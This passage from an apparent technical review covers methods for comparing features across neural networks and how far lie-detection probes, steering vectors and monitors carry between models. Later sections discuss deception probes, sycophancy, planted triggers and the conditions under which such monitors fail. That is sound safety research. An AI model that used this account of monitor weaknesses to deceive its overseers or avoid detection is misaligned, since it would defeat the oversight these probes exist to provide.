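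This reply assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly. Suppose a network uses a feature that is present whenever two units have the same sign. No rotation can put this feature on an axis of its own, so a researcher who swaps one axis at a time might wrongly conclude that the network does not use it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because linear maps can miss nonlinear variables, while unrestricted maps can find variables the network does not use. They cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect a linear encoding. Even with linear maps, swap accuracy sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps had learned part of the task too.

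Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a more direct reason for caution about linear maps. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The network predicts "is" when the first is negative and "are" when it is positive. The second records the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb. "The man next to the counter" produces the state (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" produces (−1, 2). If a researcher rotates the states by 45 degrees and replaces only the man's component along (1, 1) with the woman's, the man's state becomes (1, 0), and the network predicts "are". Gender now appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, because the rotated axis combines the direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

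Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in grammatical agreement tasks and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high swap accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear or rotation maps. Grant likewise acknowledges that Model Alignment Search cannot guarantee that a swap excludes irrelevant activity.

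### Several explanations for one network

A swap test may also support several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can do this. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

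The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. In further tests, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 for networks with five. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

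Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough to predict and control the network. It matters more for the claim that two networks share an algorithm. One researcher could find the first XOR algorithm in network A, another could find the second in network B, and both could wrongly conclude that the networks differ, even though each algorithm fits both networks. Finding the same algorithm in both networks would be just as inconclusive. These networks are tiny, and nobody can exhaustively search a large language model to check whether the problem is as severe there.

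Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to name it. They create variants of each model by changing components that do not affect the task, then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

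The first test of congruity used transformers with six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms based on sorting, but 0.01 between these and the two based on counting. For completing sentences about two people, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But models in a family also share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which could by itself make their activations similar. The method also requires knowing which components matter for the task, and the 85 perfect XOR circuits show that this may not have a unique answer.

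### States the network never reaches on its own

A swap can combine values that never occur together in normal use. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates eventually produces such states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with those coordinates. It also reports that, for each of three common methods, including a version of DAS, the altered states differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

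This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It can be misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues built a small example in which inputs from two classes, A and B, produce four possible states:

| Class | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

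One unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four states. The researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. That change alone makes the network choose class A. But natural inputs from class A activate two other units and never this one, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the intervention shows how the network recognises class A.

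A partial remedy is to penalise unnatural states while training the map. For each swap, the researcher averages natural states that already have the values the swap should produce, such as a count of 2 together with the target's other properties. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and this average. Grant first introduced the penalty for comparisons with brains, where researchers can often record activity but cannot swap it. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the swapped states more natural without reducing swap accuracy.

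In artificial data with ten classes, a map trained only with a version of this penalty also worked better on held-out classes than one trained only on behaviour. Accuracy on the held-out classes tended to be lower when the swapped states had been more unnatural during training. This is evidence that the problem has practical consequences, but the penalty only makes interference from unused pathways less likely and does not rule it out.

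### Carrying an intervention to another model

A researcher who can control a feature in one model may want to make the same change in another. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studied when this is possible for a concept that occupies a block of several coordinates. They proved that an intervention on a whole block keeps its meaning if the second representation differs from the first only in the order of the blocks and the mixing of coordinates within each block. Any other invertible change breaks the correspondence for at least one possible set of concepts, though it may preserve it for a particular set.

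Suppose x₁ and x₂ are separate blocks in the first model, and the second model represents the same information as y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 in the first model is then equivalent to setting y₁ equal to y₂ in the second. Because y₂ varies with the input, no fixed value of y₁ reproduces this change. Rotating the coordinates inside a larger block doesn't cause this problem if the researcher replaces the whole block.

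Zaghw and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known factors. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed new data accurately. They then changed a factor in the reference model, used a fitted linear map to carry the edited block to each of the four, and compared the output with the correct one. The normalised error was at most 0.012, versus about 0.008 when the same models reconstructed unedited data.

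The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the blocks and which concept each represents. In the experiment, the autoencoders' design matched the way the data had been generated, and labelled examples identified the concepts. Researchers studying a language model usually have neither advantage.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies a similar idea to steering and probes. A learned map carries one model's activations into a second model that has a steering method, and another map carries the resulting change back. The paper compares each result with two limits, the first model's performance without steering and its performance with a steering method trained directly for it. The paper's own alignment method did best on all three datasets. The comparison shows how much of the possible benefit survives the transfer, but better steering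 does not by itself show that the two models use the same feature.

### Controls for learned swaps

The most informative control is to repeat the whole procedure, including training the map, on untrained networks. In the experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost the same on Pythia before and after training, so its accuracy was not evidence of what the model had learned. A linear map's scores did differ between the two. Grant reports no comparison with untrained networks for Model Alignment Search. It would also be useful to add the original language model, before fine-tuning, to the toxicity experiment, because all the toxic and nontoxic versions inherited its coordinates and most of its abilities.

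A small shared subspace restricts the map, much as a low rank does in stitching. A full rotation of 128 dimensions has 8,128 free parameters, while choosing four axes takes 502 per network. Grant trained each pair of matrices on 10,000 swaps, so high accuracy with four shared dimensions is harder to attribute to memorisation. Reporting accuracy for several subspace sizes shows how flexible the map must be to produce the result. A small subspace can still allow parasite features, since the example with gender and verbs needed only one axis.

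Test swaps should include values absent from training, not just new pairings of familiar ones. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested maps on sentences with names absent from training, accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had been nearly perfect on familiar names. Grant's counting experiments drew training and test swaps from the same range of 1 to 20. A harder test would train the map on counts up to 15 and test it on larger ones. Success would be hard to explain by memorisation, though failure would be ambiguous if the networks encode large numbers differently.

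Like stitching, swaps should work in both directions. The accuracy of swaps within each network sets a ceiling for swaps between networks. If swaps within each network are only 85% accurate, 80% between networks is close to the best one could expect, and most of the errors come from failing to isolate the variable within each network. If swaps within each network are almost perfect, 80% between networks points to a real difference between the two.

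## Which claims each test supports in alignment work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a kind of error that more data cannot fix, in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another. For example, they may show that a probe can read a concept from a layer, then conclude that the network uses that concept in its computation. The table gives the strongest claim each test can support, provided the controls in the last column rule out the obvious alternatives.

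| Test | Strongest claim it supports | What people often wrongly conclude | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit correlation | Two units respond alike to inputs like those tested | The units have the same meaning or the same effect | Search repeated on shuffled inputs, predictions from the current token, new inputs |
| CKA | Two layers arrange the inputs similarly along their strongest directions | The layers share most features, or one particular feature | Debiasing or a permutation test, removal of outliers, untrained networks |
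| Procrustes | One rotation roughly aligns the two layers | Individual features match | Separate inputs for fitting and scoring, a control that aligns only the variances |
| Stitching | One layer holds information that the other network can use for the task | Both layers represent the inputs in the same way | Untrained sender, a map fitted to activations, inputs that separate the possible cues |
| Matched ablation | Removing two units changes the outputs in the same way on the tested inputs | The units are the only carriers of the feature, or act alike everywhere | Shuffled matches, equally active random units, a check for backups |
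| Interchange intervention | A value from one network can replace the corresponding value in the other | Both networks run the same algorithm | Untrained networks, values absent from training, swaps within each network and in both directions |

A good result on one test only roughly predicts results on the others. In the small artificial model that Bal studied, removing a latent tended to affect a known feature more selectively when the latent's direction matched that feature more closely. But the correlation was 0.657, so match quality accounted for less than half of the variation in selectivity.

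### "This probe will work on another model"

A developer who has validated a probe on one model may want to use it on a separately trained model, which requires translating the probe into the new model's coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitting linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts without labels.

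Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations on the same text, and suppose that h_A ≈ M h_B + b. A probe w for model A then gives the score

w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

so Mᵀw is the equivalent probe for model B. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so the researcher has to multiply it by the map that runs from A to B instead. For example, suppose B's activations are (10x₁, x₂) whenever A's are (x₁, x₂). The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), while the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). The two rules agree only if the map is a rotation.

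Sadeghi and Becker tested probes that detect true answers and positive reviews. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and each model's own probes reached 0.96–0.98. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the margin above 0.5, for an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.94. When they translated probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, the figure was between −10% and 17%, so a poor translation can make a shared concept look absent.

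AUROC can understate how much performance a monitor would lose after a probe is translated. Suppose the probe's scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and translation lowers its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.89. The probe keeps 85% of its AUROC advantage over chance (0.5). But if the monitor may flag only 1% of harmless inputs, the share of harmful inputs it catches falls from 56% to 28%.

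Translation is easier between related models. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) mapped activations between two Pythia models trained on the same text. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter model to the 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

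A probe can also fail on the same model when the data changes. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), earlier lie detectors had picked up on negation, improbable text or writing style, and a nearly perfect probe could do worse than guessing on other data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), all the probes for Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other tests of truth, so it usually ranked false statements as truer than true ones.

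The same paper found that fine-tuning can change how far a probe generalises. Probes transferred fairly well between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other kinds of falsehood in base models, but much less well in chat models. A lie detector validated on a base model could therefore miss sycophancy once the model is fine-tuned for chat.

A probe may also detect something narrower than its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and notes that some of the "deception" probes had effectively learned to detect lies. A misleading answer made up of true statements is deceptive but not a lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception. One of its results uses the best probe for each dataset after trying them all. That result is an upper limit on performance, because a developer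 has to choose a probe before knowing which answers are deceptive.

A researcher who claims that a probe will work on a new model needs labelled examples from that model, covering the kinds of input the probe will monitor. The useful measure is the share of harmful inputs the probe catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate, with the threshold fixed in advance. Comparing the translated probe with one trained directly on the new model shows how much performance was lost in the translation.

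### "This steering vector will carry over"

Sadeghi and Becker also translated steering vectors between the three models. Each vector was the difference between a model's average activations on positive and negative examples. They scaled the vectors so that each changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The translated vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their accuracy.

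The evidence for this gap between probes and steering is suggestive but not firm. The probes' AUROC was close to its maximum, which hides some of their loss. With a measure that avoids this problem, the probes were ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but 13–47% on the texts about truth and sentiment, so the maps may have caused part of the loss in steering.

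A translated vector can steer a model without pointing in the same direction as that model's own vector. For sentiment, the vectors translated into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no better than those of vectors made with shuffled labels, but they had about 70% of its steering effect. Within a single model, the best probe for true answers was a weak steering vector, with 21–64% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector. Showing that a direction works as a probe is therefore not enough to recommend it for steering.

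Another of their experiments shows why random directions are an essential control. Steering the models towards "unknown" made them decline more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The increase was 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points. Translated vectors produced 30–79% of the increase from the receiving model's own vector, but in Qwen a random direction also produced 30%.

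Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferred vectors for individual words. For each word, they estimated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering power of vectors translated by an unrestricted linear map. In one demonstration, they added a text-only model's vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to a vision model's representation of a dog photograph, and the vision model answered "elephant".

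The 92% figure compares two kinds of map and doesn't measure how effective a rotated vector is relative to the receiving model's own. Some of the agreement comes from the models' output weights. In late layers, the arrangement of the word vectors had a CKA of 0.78 between model families, but the output weights alone had a CKA of 0.64. A vector for "elephant" is also probably easier to transfer between models than one for honesty.

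An average success rate can hide complete failures in individual cases. Chen and colleagues steered Gemma 2 models of two sizes to reply in a different language, using vectors translated between the two models. The vectors worked on average, but success rates for individual languages clustered near full success or near none, and were higher for common languages. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also reports that most, but not all, vectors from smaller Llama 3 models had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version.

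*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) translates a steering vector v from one model to another as Av + p, where p is the constant term of the map. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so the constant should cancel. Keeping it adds p to every translated vector, which can have an effect of its own, so a researcher who keeps it should also try steering with p alone.

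To claim that a steering vector carries over to another model, a researcher should measure its effect on that model separately for each behaviour. The researcher should also compare the vector with the receiving model's own vector, a random direction and a vector made with shuffled labels, keeping side effects equal across all four.

### "Many models have this feature, so it is important"

Many models have a comma detector because text is full of commas, so recurrence across models is, on its own, weak evidence that a feature is important. The same is true of recurrence across tasks. Hoang and colleagues found latents in Gemma that recurred across several tasks in which the model had to use information from its prompt. They treated this recurrence only as evidence of an association and used ablations, with equally active latents as controls, to show importance.

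Latents that recur across SAEs also tend to fire more often, which could by itself make removing them more harmful. A removal test therefore needs to compare them with other latents that are similarly active. A claim about many models requires running this test in each of them on a named task. A small effect would not prove that the feature is unimportant, since other parts of the model may compensate.

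A feature found in only one model can still matter for safety. If an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in one model, the feature that detects it may exist nowhere else. An auditor who studies only widely shared features would miss it.

### "Fine-tuning added or removed this feature"

Claims that a feature is missing are harder to support, because a search can fail even when the feature is there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that fine-tuning removed a feature, and a researcher fails to find it among the latents of the fine-tuned model. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had no match for 58% of each other's latents, although they were trained on the same model. If the search misses surviving features equally often, its failure raises the probability of removal only from 50% to 63%. A search through eight SAEs, which still missed about 35% of latents, would raise it to 74%.

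A feature that survives fine-tuning can seem to disappear if the test inputs don't activate it, if the fine-tuned model encodes it in a way that a linear method cannot detect, or if one latent is split into several.

A crosscoder trains one set of latents on both models, so there are no separate sets to match. Each latent has a single activation f for a given input but a separate decoder direction for each model, d_base and d_chat. If d_base is almost zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this conclusion was often wrong.

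They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, whose base direction was at most a fifth as long as their chat direction. Most were not specific to the chat model. The cause was a penalty in the training loss:

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This penalty can make a feature that is weaker in the base model look exclusive to the chat model. As in the earlier example of reasoning text, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the feature's strength in each model. Suppose that amount is 0.3, and the feature's strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The crosscoder then assigns the feature a strength of 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model.

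The penalty can also split a shared feature into two latents. It is the same for one latent with directions in both models as for two latents that fire together, one for each model, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" latents with identical directions.

To detect these errors, they multiplied each latent's contribution by the number that made it best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. The first number divided by the second is near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.3. To distinguish splitting from erasure, they applied the same calculation separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed.

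Training with BatchTopK largely solved both problems. BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, so two latents use up more of the limit than one, and it does not directly penalize the length of a direction. Minder and colleagues then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Near the start of a reply, the half of the candidate latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the models' output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the important ones.

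Even the better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. All its latents together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. A comparison on ordinary web text could also miss some changes, because 40% of the crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

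A researcher who claims that fine-tuning added a feature should first look for it in the base model, both by matching latents and by training a probe directly on labelled examples. A claim that fine-tuning removed a feature needs the same search in the fine-tuned model. The researcher should also test the search method on features known to be present. If it misses only 5% of similar features, a failed search raises the probability of removal from 50% to about 95%.

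### How strict the evidence should be

A correlational match is often enough for exploration, where a false match wastes only the time spent inspecting it. Chen and colleagues translated an SAE from a small model to a larger one and used it as the starting point for further training. Reaching a given level of accuracy took 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. Any latents that translated badly could still change during training, so the researchers didn't have to prove that the models shared them. Grant's comparison with known toxic models could similarly help an auditor decide which models to inspect first.

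Weak evidence of a match can also be enough if the researcher can test the transfer directly. A probe that catches harmful requests on a representative sample from the new model is useful whether or not it detects the same feature. But such a sample can be hard to get. A developer can collect harmful requests, but may have no examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative.

Stricter standards make sense when missing a feature could do serious harm. Suppose a monitor catches all 24 lies in a test. If the examples are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 12%. The monitor would have to catch 299 out of 299 lies to show, at the same confidence level, that it misses fewer than 1%.

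The cautious choice of cut-off depends on the claim. A high cut-off reduces false matches, so it is the cautious choice for someone who wants to reuse a monitor. But it also makes more features seem to be missing, so an auditor who wants to show that fine-tuning removed a dangerous feature should use a low cut-off and inspect even the weak matches.

### A "deceptive answer" feature in two models

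Suppose that a latent in model A is active when the model gives an answer it knows to be false, and a researcher wants to show that model B has the same feature. (The results for A and B are invented.)

The first difficulty is choosing the inputs. If both models read the same deceptive transcript, neither is deceiving anyone, so the latents might only detect lies in text. The researcher has each model answer 400 questions that it can answer correctly, once honestly and once under an instruction to mislead the user. Matching rows of the two representation matrices come from the same question and instruction. The researcher uses half of the questions to find the latent in B that best matches A's latent. On the other half, the two latents have a correlation of 0.8, far above the level for shuffled pairings. So far, this shows that the two latents respond similarly to the honest and misleading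 conditions.

When a deception probe transfers between models, the instruction to lie could explain the result. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained deception probes on three small language models and tested each on the other two, using similarities to 48 fixed prompts as common coordinates. The average AUROC was 0.93, but the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87–0.90. For transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. Nyoma could not tell whether prompt length had caused the original result or the padding had disturbed Phi-3.

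The researcher therefore makes the prompts the same length and adds honest mistakes, requests for fiction, and cases where the model ignored the instruction and told the truth. Both latents still activate only on the lies. The researcher can now reasonably say that both latents detect instructed lies, but not that either model uses its latent to lie.

Next, the researcher removes each latent. Under the misleading instruction, false answers fall from 90% to 40% in A and from 90% to 45% in B, while removing other, equally active latents changes the rate by at most 3 percentage points. The probability of the correct answer also rises on mostly the same questions in both models. These results support the claim that the two latents have similar causal effects on instructed lies for questions like these. If B had kept lying, its latent might have been correlated with lying without causing it, or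 other latents might have compensated for its removal.

Steering would be a further test, but its result depends on the criterion for success. Nyoma added a deception direction to Qwen2.5 while it answered honestly, and the correct word disappeared from its answers about all eight facts. But the model was producing incoherent text, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, none of the eight counted as a success.

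The researcher uses this stricter criterion for an interchange intervention. A map trained on half of the questions transfers the relevant part of A's state during a lie into B while B is answering honestly. On new questions, B gives a plausible false answer 60% of the time, compared with 70% for swaps within B and 5% for a map fitted to mismatched questions. Swaps from B to A work about as well. The researcher can now say that the two models have interchangeable states that switch them from honest answers to instructed lies. Finding out whether they produce those lies by the same algorithm would require a test like Sun and Toneva's.

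Finally, the researcher tests other kinds of deception. Both latents respond when the models bluff in a game without being told which false answer to give, but neither responds to sycophancy or to misleading answers made up of true statements. "Deliberate false answer" would therefore be a more accurate name than "deceptive answer", which is too broad. A monitor built on B's latent would need a separate test at realistic rates of lying. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a monitor that catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers will raise about 11 false alarms for every lie it catches.
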